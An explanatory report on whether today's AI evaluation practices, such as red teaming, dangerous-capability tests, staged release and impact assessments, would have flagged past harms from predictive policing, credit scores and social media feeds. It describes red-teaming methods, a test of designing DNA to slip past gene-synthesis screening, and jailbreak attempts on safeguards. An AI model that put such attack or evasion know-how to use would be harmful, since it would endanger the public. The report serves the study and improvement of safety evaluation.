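# Would today's AI evaluation methods have caught past technology harms?

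## The question, the four evaluation practices and the three past cases

Pre-deployment evaluation is any test or assessment of a system before the public uses it at full scale. Companies that build large AI models now do a good deal of it, mostly through four practices. In red teaming, testers try to make a system produce harmful or unintended behaviour. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon. In staged release, a developer gives a system to a small group first and widens access only if monitoring shows no serious problem. An impact assessment is a document, written before a system is used, that predicts who the system may harm and how, and sets out what its operator will do about it.

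Nobody knows very well how reliable these practices are, partly because the worst harms they target have not happened. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that some of its safeguards must address harms "that have never been realized". If a company tests a model for help with biological weapons and finds little, the lack of a later attack doesn't show that the test was right, because perhaps nobody tried to carry out an attack.

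Older technologies do have known outcomes. Predictive policing software, credit scores and social media recommender feeds all came into wide use before today's evaluation practices took shape, and critics later attributed serious harm to each of them. If today's methods, applied in advance, would have flagged those harms, that is some evidence that the methods work. If not, they may be missing similar harms in newer systems. The check is imperfect because three cases are few and hindsight makes warning signs too easy to find. It is also a better test for slow, widespread harms than for sudden catastrophes, since a method that would have overlooked a biased credit score might still be good at spotting a model that can design a pathogen.

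### How the four practices work in 2026

Red teaming came to AI from military planning and computer security. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events. It describes most red-teaming exercises on generative AI as having four steps. Organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke undesirable behaviour, and then analyse the results so that developers can fix faults and test later models. The third step usually means writing prompts, by hand or with software.

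The makeup of a red team has a large effect on what it finds. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises and found three types of team: handpicked experts, crowds from gig-work platforms or live events, and language models that developers used to attack other models. The crowds had limited time and tended to focus on areas where the model misbehaved easily, so harder areas may have gone entirely untested. Experts had more time, and sometimes a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Instructions ranged from a specific worry, such as national security, to a general request for anything "harmful". Developers published examples of the bad behaviour in only three of the six cases, and no standard requires them to.

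Microsoft's red team has a more clearly defined task. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise starting from the possible damage and working backwards to how someone could cause it. To guess at the damage, the team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. Its members play ordinary users as well as attackers, because a system can also fail people who mean no harm. The team identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes.

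The output is often a mix of transcripts and expert scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives an unusually full account. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence used an earlier version of the model, with its safeguards removed, to try to develop catastrophic scenarios. Each then scored the "uplift", or how much the model had added, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert could give). They also scored how feasible the plan was, from 0 to 3. The biologists' median uplift score was 2, which means help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, so the choice of experts can change the finding when panels are this small.

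A dangerous-capability evaluation is more formal and is meant to inform a decision. Developers start with a threat model, a detailed account of how severe harm could occur, and use it to define a threshold. At OpenAI, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. Staff then choose automated tests as proxies for that ability and decide in advance which score counts as a warning. They run the tests on a variant of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might get around refusals, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

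The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper work, such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed the threshold, a second report covers the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, which the company's top leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

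Test scores alone seldom determine how a developer judges a model's risk. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. It succeeded with one of ten pathogens, while even the lower level of concern required success with all ten. Anthropic also doubted whether that test measured anything a real laboratory could use. After weighing this evidence, the company decided to treat the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applied the matching protections. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer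 make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and on the release plans that depend on it.

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest recent case of a test result changing the timing and terms of a release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its highest danger level, "Critical", for the model's hacking ability. In further testing, Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, staff built a new set from 20 recent ones, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described delays to parts of the model's development and release while engineers strengthened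 its protections. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement (*Safety overview*, 2026).

Astra's release was also staged. Most users got the model with its advanced hacking abilities restricted, a small group of testers got fuller access, and a programme for security defenders was to follow. Anthropic had done something similar earlier in the year. In April it gave Claude Mythos to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. In June it opened a version called Fable 5 to everyone, with software that passes risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, as described in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetted organisations could use a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups spent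 what Anthropic said were thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards (Quartz, 2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across the board. Quartz also reported that within days of the launch the company had to shut both models down under a US export-control directive. It restored them on 1 July.

A government ordered that halt, whereas in the textbook case the developer watches a small group and stops if the results look bad. These releases also sort people by how much the developer trusts them, which guards against misuse by a few but is a poor way to measure a product's gradual effects on ordinary users. Web companies have long used another method, the A/B test, in which they give a random share of users the new version and compare them with the rest. Any live trial can hurt the people in it. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024),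 in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, propose that evaluators estimate the information a test will yield, then subtract the harm it may do and its cost. They point to Tesla, whose live testing of self-driving cars on Californian roads drew wide criticism after crashes.

Impact assessments are mostly paperwork, and governments use them more than AI laboratories do. Before a Canadian federal department puts an automated decision system into service, its officials complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. They state what the system decides and about whom, where its data come from, how long the effects of a decision last and whether they are reversible. They also answer questions about consultation and safeguards. The answers produce a score and one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements,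 such as outside review and human involvement in decisions. The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the form. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the operation of systems at the highest impact level.

European data-protection law has a looser equivalent. An organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data must describe it, justify it as necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to people, and list its countermeasures. The organisation approves its own assessment, taking advice from its data protection officer if it has one. It must consult the regulator if the risk would still be high after the countermeasures.

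The closest equivalent at an AI laboratory is probably the risk report that Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months. It covers possible harms, evidence, countermeasures and the argument that the benefits justify the risk. But it deals only with catastrophic risks, and it covers the company's models in general, whereas a Canadian official has to consider one system and the people it will make decisions about.

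### The model, its users and the society around them

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) separate evaluations into three levels, according to how much of a system's surroundings they examine. At the capability level, evaluators examine the AI system itself, including its outputs, training data and components. At the human interaction level, they study what happens when people use it. At the systemic impact level, they study its effect on the institutions, economy and environment in which it operates.

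Their own example is misinformation. Testing a model alone can show how often it produces false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on the reader, the setting, and whether the application labels machine-made text, so measuring belief requires studying users. Whether public trust in the news declines also depends on things like the strength of fact-checking institutions, which neither a model test nor a user study will capture. This last kind of harm is systemic, meaning it arises from use across a society or institution and isn't visible in any single output.

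Weidinger and colleagues wrote about generative AI but thought their scheme might suit other kinds, and it fits the older systems fairly well. With predictive policing, an evaluator could check the software's forecasts, watch what officers do when they receive them, or examine a city's crime records after a year of patrols based on them. These are separate studies, and a good result in the first doesn't guarantee good results in the others.

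Red teaming and capability tests belong mainly to the first level. There is some overlap, because a red-teamer who struggles to misuse a system learns how much trouble a real attacker would have. Of the four practices, only staged release observes large numbers of real users. Impact assessment can reach the third level, but it forecasts effects rather than measuring them.

### What it takes to catch a harm

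"Caught" is vague, so it helps to split it into four conditions: someone must look for the harm, the test must be able to show it, the result must arrive before wide use, and someone must act on that result.

The first condition can easily fail because developers use set criteria to choose their targets. OpenAI most closely tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible on that scale with earlier tools) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under these criteria, the company dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead address political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring for violations after release. A harm that builds slowly and could in principle be remedied falls outside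 the criteria, however large it grows. Much of what critics allege about the three older technologies fits this description, though other tests may cover such harms.

Testing for a harm is not enough if the test is a poor measure of it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, and a version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive. The test had apparently become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and the campaign's targets were simulated people.

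Timing is difficult for a different reason. Some effects appear only at scale, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, and some are too small to detect in one person's use but add up across a population. Evidence of such harms may not exist until the damage has begun. Evaluators can fall back on forecasts or experience with comparable technologies, but this evidence is weaker and easier for a company with a launch date to dismiss.

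Unless a government steps in, every arrangement described above lets the organisation that wants to release the system make the decision. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it admits this publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic can use its reports to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Such openness has some value, but it does not prevent harm if a company goes ahead with a release.

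A three-step scale rates whether a practice finds a harm. A practice *would have flagged* the harm if it finds it when people carry it out as they normally do. It *could have flagged* the harm if it finds it only when someone aims it there, meaning that the test was capable but nobody was looking. It *would have missed* the harm if it does not find it at all. The scale does not cover whether anyone acts on the finding, since people can ignore a warning that is accurate and early.

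### The three cases

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen or, less often, who will be involved. The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of work by Californian academics with the Los Angeles police, who stopped using it in 2020. For each shift, it marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where officers should spend spare time. Dozens of American police departments bought such tools during the 2010s, while Chicago's police scored individuals on their risk of involvement in a shooting. The main allegation is that the software creates a feedback loop, in which its outputs change the data it later learns from, so that an initial error can grow. If police have watched a neighbourhood closely, they will have recorded more crime there, so the software will send them back and they will record still more. Hardly anyone denies that police records reflect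 police habits as well as crime. People disagree about how far the loop ran in practice, given that vendors said they relied on crimes reported by victims and not on arrests, and about whether the software did worse than commanders who had always sent patrols to familiar places.

A credit score uses records of past borrowing to estimate how likely someone is to fall behind on a debt. Statistical scoring dates from the 1950s. The general-purpose FICO score was introduced in the United States in 1989 and spread to mortgages in the mid-1990s, after the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac encouraged lenders to use it. American law forbids lenders to take race into account. Critics say that scoring still leads to more refusals and more expensive loans for Black and Hispanic applicants, and that it works badly for people with short credit histories. Both sides accept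 that average scores differ between racial groups. Defenders reply that the scores reflect real differences in repayment, which come from unequal wealth and income, and that scoring replaced loan officers who had more freedom to act on their prejudices. Better data can settle the part of this dispute that concerns accuracy, but not the disagreement over what a fair score would be.

Recommender feeds choose and order the posts or videos that each user sees. Most of the large ones have relied on engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, comment, share or keep watching. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, YouTube began to favour viewing time over clicks in 2012, and Twitter and Instagram moved away from purely chronological feeds in 2016. By then billions of people were using such systems. The alleged harms are the broadest and most disputed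 of the three cases. They include the spread of falsehood and outrage, political polarisation, damage to teenagers' mental health and, in Myanmar, the circulation of hatred against the Rohingya minority before and during the army's attacks on them. Platforms answer that people seek out divisive material and that polarisation has older causes. Researchers disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the ranking, to social media in general, and to the societies that adopted it.

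## How to judge an old technology without hindsight

Nobody ran a 2026-style evaluation on PredPol, the FICO score or Facebook's News Feed before launch, so anyone asking what one would have found has to imagine the results while already knowing how things turned out. Policy analysts and historians had the same problem in the 1970s, when they wanted to know whether a new method called technology assessment worked.

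### Retrospective technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of what a technology may do to society, especially its unintended, indirect or delayed effects. According to the International Association for Impact Assessment's *Technology Assessment*, the policy analyst Joe Coates gave the first formal definition along these lines in 1976. *Choosing Our Technological Futures* (Anderson, 2025) explains that the work requires forecasting both how the technology will develop and how society will change in response. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to do this work for legislators, and cut off its funding in 1995.

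The forecast about society is much harder than the other one. Coates once traced a path from television to divorce. In this account, people who watch television go to fewer club meetings, see less of their neighbours, become isolated, rely too heavily on their spouses and eventually split up. Each step is believable, but if each of the five had a 70% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance. An imaginative assessor can build a chain like this for almost any product.

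In 1973, the medievalist Lynn White, president of the American Historical Association, complained in an address to the association that technology assessment lacked "a sense of depth in time". By then, assessors were starting to try their methods on the past. In a retrospective technology assessment, a team applies the usual tools to the early days of a technology whose later history is known, using only information available at the time. It then compares the result with what happened. Anderson gives the example of whether an early assessment of nuclear power would have noticed that there was no way to store the waste for the long term.

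The historian Joel Tarr brought this work together at a conference on the method at Carnegie-Mellon University in December 1976. He wrote the next year that the full effects of a technological change are nearly impossible to predict, because they depend on wider social and economic forces. By 1982 there was enough of this work for another historian, Howard Segal, to publish a review of it.

In one of the most ambitious of these studies, *Forecasting the Telephone* (1982), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared early forecasts about the telephone with what followed. People had expected it to strengthen democracy, help grassroots organisers, let families move out of the cities and change how armies fight, according to a summary by Elon University. Journalists and reformers also wrongly predicted that it would defeat crime. Law enforcement experts and the developers of the telephone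 system had not made that prediction.

The developers' own forecasts were often better. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors that wires would connect homes, shops and factories to a central office, and that other lines would connect the offices of different cities. His successors built roughly that. Bell and his partners had to consider who would pay for a telephone and what the wires would cost, which probably kept their forecasts realistic. They also had an advantage over outside assessors because they could build what they had predicted.

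Technical knowledge was not enough by itself. Elisha Gray, who came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office, had written in 1875 that the "talking telegraph" had no commercial value for the time being. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* tells this story and also describes a largely forgotten use of the telephone, broadcasting. A Hungarian service that opened in 1893 sent news, stock prices and concerts down the line to more than six thousand subscribers. An honest assessor in 1880 would have spent a good deal of time on broadcasting, but a modern one reconstructing that assessment is tempted to skip to the uses that survived. Similarly, an evaluator of Facebook's News Feed at its launch in 2006 might well have put the most effort into privacy, because the loudest complaint then was that the feed announced people's small doings to all their friends.

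American Heritage quotes Pool's conclusion that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". The telephone probably helped people move to the suburbs and also helped firms crowd into skyscrapers, and it is still difficult to say how much it contributed to either. This makes it hard to mark old forecasts right or wrong. Researchers still disagree about the effects of recommender feeds, for example. Until a dispute about a harm is settled, we can judge whether an evaluation would have raised the harm as a possibility, but not whether the evaluation would have been correct.

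The method never became a routine check on forecasting. Anderson says it became another way of doing history, whether or not it improved assessments of the future. The 2017 paper *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* argues that technology assessors still seldom use historical scholarship and mostly pick their historical examples by intuition.

### How accurate have advance forecasts been?

Several researchers have checked old predictions against what happened. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, did this for predictions Americans made over those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, which is a problem for impact assessment. Expertise in the particular field made no difference to accuracy, and general technical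 expertise made little.

That last result seems to clash with the good record of the telephone's developers. The most likely explanation is that Bell's circle consists of people who succeeded and then had some power over the outcome, whereas Wise counted forecasters of every sort. Today's AI laboratories resemble Bell in this respect. They may well be good at predicting what they will build, but that doesn't guarantee they can predict how it will affect a school or a police force.

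A later check of 100 forecasts for the year 2000 by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener found that more than half had not happened by then, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*. About 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. So forecasts about computers are perhaps more reliable than most, although it is much easier to predict that machines will get faster than to predict what people will use them for.

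The size of a systemic harm depends on how many people use a product, which is also hard to predict. *When Media Are New*, a history of how people take up new media, calls such forecasts "highly unreliable". In the 1980s the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told AT&T to expect a total market of 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. AT&T left the business, and about a decade later spent $16 billion to get back in. Forecasts can also be too high. In 1998 Wall Street analysts expected 30 million satellite phone subscribers by 2006, but the leading service had about half a million. An impact assessment of the first mobile phones might have described their effects correctly and still dismissed them as a niche concern.

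These tallies are hard to interpret without knowing how bold each prediction was. Being right 40% of the time about events that everyone else thought absurd would be impressive. An evaluator also doesn't need to predict every outcome correctly. According to IAIA, the purpose of technology assessment has always been early warning. A warning is useful if it prompts someone to look more closely, even if the feared outcome doesn't happen.

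### A procedure for the AI cases

A fair retrospective test of red teaming or impact assessment would start by setting an information cut-off, so that the assessor uses only what was known by that date. The choice of date can determine whether the method appears to catch the harm. For example, mortgage lenders adopted the FICO score some years after its launch, when there were more loan records to check it against. The sensible cut-off is the last moment before wide use, because that is when a pre-deployment evaluation would have happened.

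The cut-off applies to facts but not to methods, because the exercise is to try 2026 methods on an older system. The assessor should be free to use any result that a test could have produced by the cut-off, as long as the data for that test existed, even if nobody had written the result down. The assessors of the 1970s worked largely from documents, but an evaluation produces new information. If a lender had compared its mortgage refusals by race in 1994, for example, it might have learned something that no document contained.

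Then the assessor freezes the protocol: which tests to run, how long to spend on them, and what result will count as a flag. Canada's impact questionnaire and OpenAI's published criteria for the risks it tracks are useful because they were written for other purposes and nobody can quietly adjust them to fit the case. Without a frozen protocol, it is easy to remember what went wrong with predictive policing and add a check for feedback loops. The time limit matters because a red team with a week and no hints will find less than one with a year and a good idea of where to look.

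An assessor also has to run the same tests on technologies that turned out fine, such as spam filters or the software that reads handwritten addresses on envelopes, since neither has drawn complaints on the scale of the three cases. Choosing these technologies by a rule, such as taking every product that a trade magazine reviewed in a given year, would be better still, because an assessor who picks by hand will tend to pick ones that look obviously harmless.

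Finally, the assessors should be blind to the outcome where possible. One team prepares a file on each technology with the names removed, and another team assesses it. This might work for a credit score, especially with assessors from a country that doesn't use one, but it will hardly work for Facebook, because almost any adult would recognise a website that ranks friends' posts. Asking the assessors afterwards which technology they thought they had assessed would at least show how many had guessed. The team preparing the files knows the outcome, so it needs a rule for what to include, perhaps every technical paper and sales brochure that the vendor issued before the cut-off.

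All this would be slow and expensive. Most researchers who studied the three cases wanted to explain or measure a harm, not to assess an evaluation method, so their work tends to meet only some of these conditions.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something ended tend to overrate how likely that ending was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic experiments from 1975. Students read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the account. The other four groups also read a final sentence stating how the war had ended. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

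Students who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who were told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff repeated the exercise with other events and classes, for a total of 24 comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In another experiment, Fischhoff told the students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. This barely helped, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, the rise was 8.7 points. Asking what an evaluation team would have thought in 2006 is almost exactly the same task.

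The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for those who had read no ending. This may be the more serious distortion here, because deciding what to test is often the hard part of an evaluation. Once everyone knows that a feed may have spread hatred in Myanmar, a company's lack of staff who read Burmese looks like an obvious omission, although beforehand it would have been one of a great many gaps.

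Hindsight can also distort people's memories of what they expected. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A former engineer who says years later that the danger was obvious may be sincere but mistaken, so a dated memo from the time is much better evidence.

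*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failures. But Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), covers other studies that found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, and links it to problems in medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and the courts. The review also concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might have one.

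People can sometimes correct a probability estimate for hindsight when asked to. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people who knew the outcome first gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When they were then asked to answer as if they didn't know it, their average fell to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. It is less clear whether people can also forget which facts turned out to matter. A frozen list of tests and a file that someone else compiled by rule are better protection against that problem.

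An evaluator could measure hindsight bias using Fischhoff's design. One group of assessors would be told that the technology proved harmful, another that it proved harmless, and a third would not be told the outcome. Differences between the groups' ratings would show how much knowing the outcome contributed to a "would have flagged" verdict.

### Choosing only the technologies that went wrong

Predictive policing, credit scoring and recommender feeds are on the list because people blame them for harm. A method that predicted harm from every technology would score three out of three, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones.

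Suppose 10 of 100 new technologies are harmful, and a protocol flags 90% of the harmful ones and 40% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The protocol flags 45 technologies, including nine of the ten harmful ones. Only 20% of its flags are right, so a flagged product is still probably harmless. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. When serious harm is uncommon, even a modest rate of false alarms means that they will outnumber the correct flags. If the protocol flagged only 10% of the harmless technologies, there would be 18 flags and half would be right.

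Whether 36 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag leads to a few more weeks of testing, the delay may be well worth it, particularly since only one of the 55 unflagged technologies is harmful. Banning every flagged technology would stop nine harmful ones, but society would lose 36 useful ones. Companies under commercial pressure may also learn to ignore flags that are wrong four times out of five, including the nine that are correct.

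Three cases are also too few to get a reliable measure of even how often a method catches harmful technologies. A method that catches only 37% of them would still catch all three about one time in twenty, if the cases are independent. A perfect score therefore can't reliably distinguish a mediocre method from an excellent one. The test needs more harmful cases, along with the harmless comparison technologies in the procedure above. Until someone assembles them, a finding that a method "would have flagged" past harms shows that it can raise an alarm, but very little about how often it raises false ones.

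### Tests that people designed after the fact

Some of today's tests exist because of these cases. Evaluators now compare a model's error rates between racial groups partly because of years of argument about policing software and similar tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess risks to public debate and to users' mental health, followed a long controversy over social media feeds. It would not be surprising if such a test caught the harm that inspired it, because its designers already knew what to look for.

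The objection has less force against older tests, so it helps to know when each one originated. US federal agencies adopted the "four-fifths rule" for hiring in 1978, eleven years before the general-purpose FICO score. Under this rule, it is evidence of possible discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Mortgage lenders, who recorded applicants' race for monitoring, could have applied the same test to their decisions. For most other loans, US rules generally barred lenders from asking about race, so the test would have been much harder to run. The idea behind the feedback loop is also older than PredPol, since sociologists were already arguing in the 1960s that official crime figures partly reflect police activity.

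For newer tests, an evaluator can hold one case back. For example, they could apply the checks that came out of the disputes over policing and credit to recommender feeds and see whether those checks detect any problems. Statisticians use the same method to guard against a model that has merely memorised its data. It comes closer to showing whether tests built on old harms will detect a new kind, which is what people want to know about AI.

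Circularity, hindsight and the choice of notorious cases all make evaluation methods look better than they are. A finding that today's practices would have missed a harm therefore deserves more confidence than a finding that they would have caught it. One bias works in the opposite direction, because a list of well-known failures leaves out many harms that testing caught before launch.

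## Surveys of what evaluations measure, compared with recorded harms

Two surveys from 2025 describe in some detail the harms that people who build and study AI look for. Neither starts from the three past cases, so hindsight about them had little chance to shape the results.

### Developers' worries and recorded incidents

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card is a short document describing a model, its uses and its known risks. Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14%, had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. The team used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the mentions into seven categories, and its labels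 matched human labels on 84% of a small sample.

The team then compared the developers' worries with two other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists 967 risks taken from 43 frameworks, most of them by academic researchers. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of reported harms, and by January 2025 it held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
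|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | – | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The top two categories together make up the other 40% or so of the researchers' list. Developers write mostly about models that make errors or produce biased output. They seldom mention fraud, scams and other deliberate misuse, which account for more than a fifth of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues treat this omission as a blind spot. It has little to do with two of the past cases, because police departments and lenders used their software for its intended purpose and the alleged harm came from that use.

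Critics of policing software and credit scores mainly allege discrimination, the category that developers mention most. A developer building either system today would therefore probably consider discrimination. But warning that a model "may be biased" is much less informative than comparing refusal rates between racial groups, and many of the warnings are no more specific than "makes mistakes". Critics of recommender feeds allege a wider range of harms. Falsehood and hatred have their own categories, but political polarisation does not clearly fit any category, and developers hardly mention large-scale social effects.

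These percentages are weaker evidence about testing than they seem, because a model card doesn't reliably show what was tested. A developer may have run careful fairness tests without describing them, or copied a warning from someone else's card and tested nothing. Exact duplicates made up 96% of the risk sections. The developers' percentages include repeats, so a few widely copied cards strongly influence them. Banks and police software vendors also don't usually publish their models on Hugging Face.

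A share of mentions also measures emphasis rather than coverage. A list has to mention fraud only once for a tester to look for it, so the 4% figure doesn't show that developers failed to check for it.

### Why slow harms rarely become incidents

Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18% of the risks the researchers raise but only 4% of incidents. Perhaps researchers worry too much about it. Rao and colleagues think researchers are looking ahead, since harms of this kind take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, but the way people compile incident databases gives some support to Rao and colleagues' view.

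*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar catalogue called AIAAIC. Both catalogues define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be "sudden", so they are unlikely to include a harm that builds up over years without a triggering event. Li and colleagues also expect the catalogues to contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfakes, and too few faults that companies find in their own testing and have no duty to publish.

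News outlets are more likely to report a wrongful arrest than a slightly higher refusal rate across a million mortgage applications, at least until someone compiles the statistics. Each applicant knows only about their own refusal and may not know that software was involved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies running a system may also be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people. They then depend on reports from the people affected. Other high-risk industries routinely record near misses as well as actual harms, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

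Definitions of an incident also differ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes a "series of events" in its definition, which leaves some room for gradual harm. The European Union's AI Act includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory credit score might qualify. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, would not cover that score because it is limited to catastrophic risks and to deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models. There is also no agreed way to count a harm that one system causes in many places. A biased score used by a thousand lenders could count as one incident or a thousand, and the choice would change every percentage in the table.

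Language is another source of bias. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), the databases rely mostly on English-language news and so under-record harms to people in remote or marginalised places. They would have been slow to pick up the hatred that spread in Burmese in the early 2010s, for example.

The incident record also changes with the technology. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 generative AI incidents, whereas most of the 639 incidents in an earlier study, which covered all kinds of AI, were not malicious. The "blind spot" that Rao and colleagues identified may therefore partly reflect the recent wave of deepfakes and journalists' interest in them. If evaluators chose their tests to match the incident record, they would get better at catching sudden, newsworthy harms but might still overlook the kind critics attribute to credit scoring.

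### What published measures can detect

Surveys of the tests themselves are a more direct guide to testing than developers' warnings. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) identifies 791 measures, from 257 computing papers, of whether an AI system meets ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. About 57% assess the model, 43% its output, 25% its interaction with users and 16% its data. These figures add up to more than 100% because some measures assess several parts of a system.

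Existing measures cover credit scoring well. Rismani and colleagues linked 198 measures to the unfair distribution of resources and opportunities. One compares how often members of different groups get a favourable decision, such as a loan approval. Others compare how often the system makes mistakes about each group. An evaluator could also use some of these measures on policing software, if there were a trustworthy record of crime to check its forecasts against.

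The central allegation against policing software, that it creates a feedback loop, is harder to test this way because a loop develops over time and most of the measures are for use at a single moment. Only a few papers, on energy use and carbon emissions, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring. A single check before launch could at most show that the historical data were already skewed. The software would not yet have sent out any patrols, so there would be no loop to measure.

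Most existing measures for recommender systems cover matters other than polarisation, such as whether male and female musicians get equal exposure or how far suggestions depart from a listener's past taste. One is slightly more relevant to polarisation because it measures whether users collectively encounter content that fosters a shared cultural experience. Rismani and colleagues classed 205 measures as relating to society-wide harm. All of them concerned either how well people can understand a system or its environmental impact, and none measured cultural, socioeconomic or political harm.

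The review also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. The measures may still be useful, but nobody has shown how much harm a good score prevents. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Without one, an evaluator might learn that a system approves 70% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants and still have no agreed basis for calling this a problem. Lending and hiring are better off than most fields because they have the four-fifths rule, but this system would pass it, since the ratio of the two approval rates is about 86%, above the 80% threshold.

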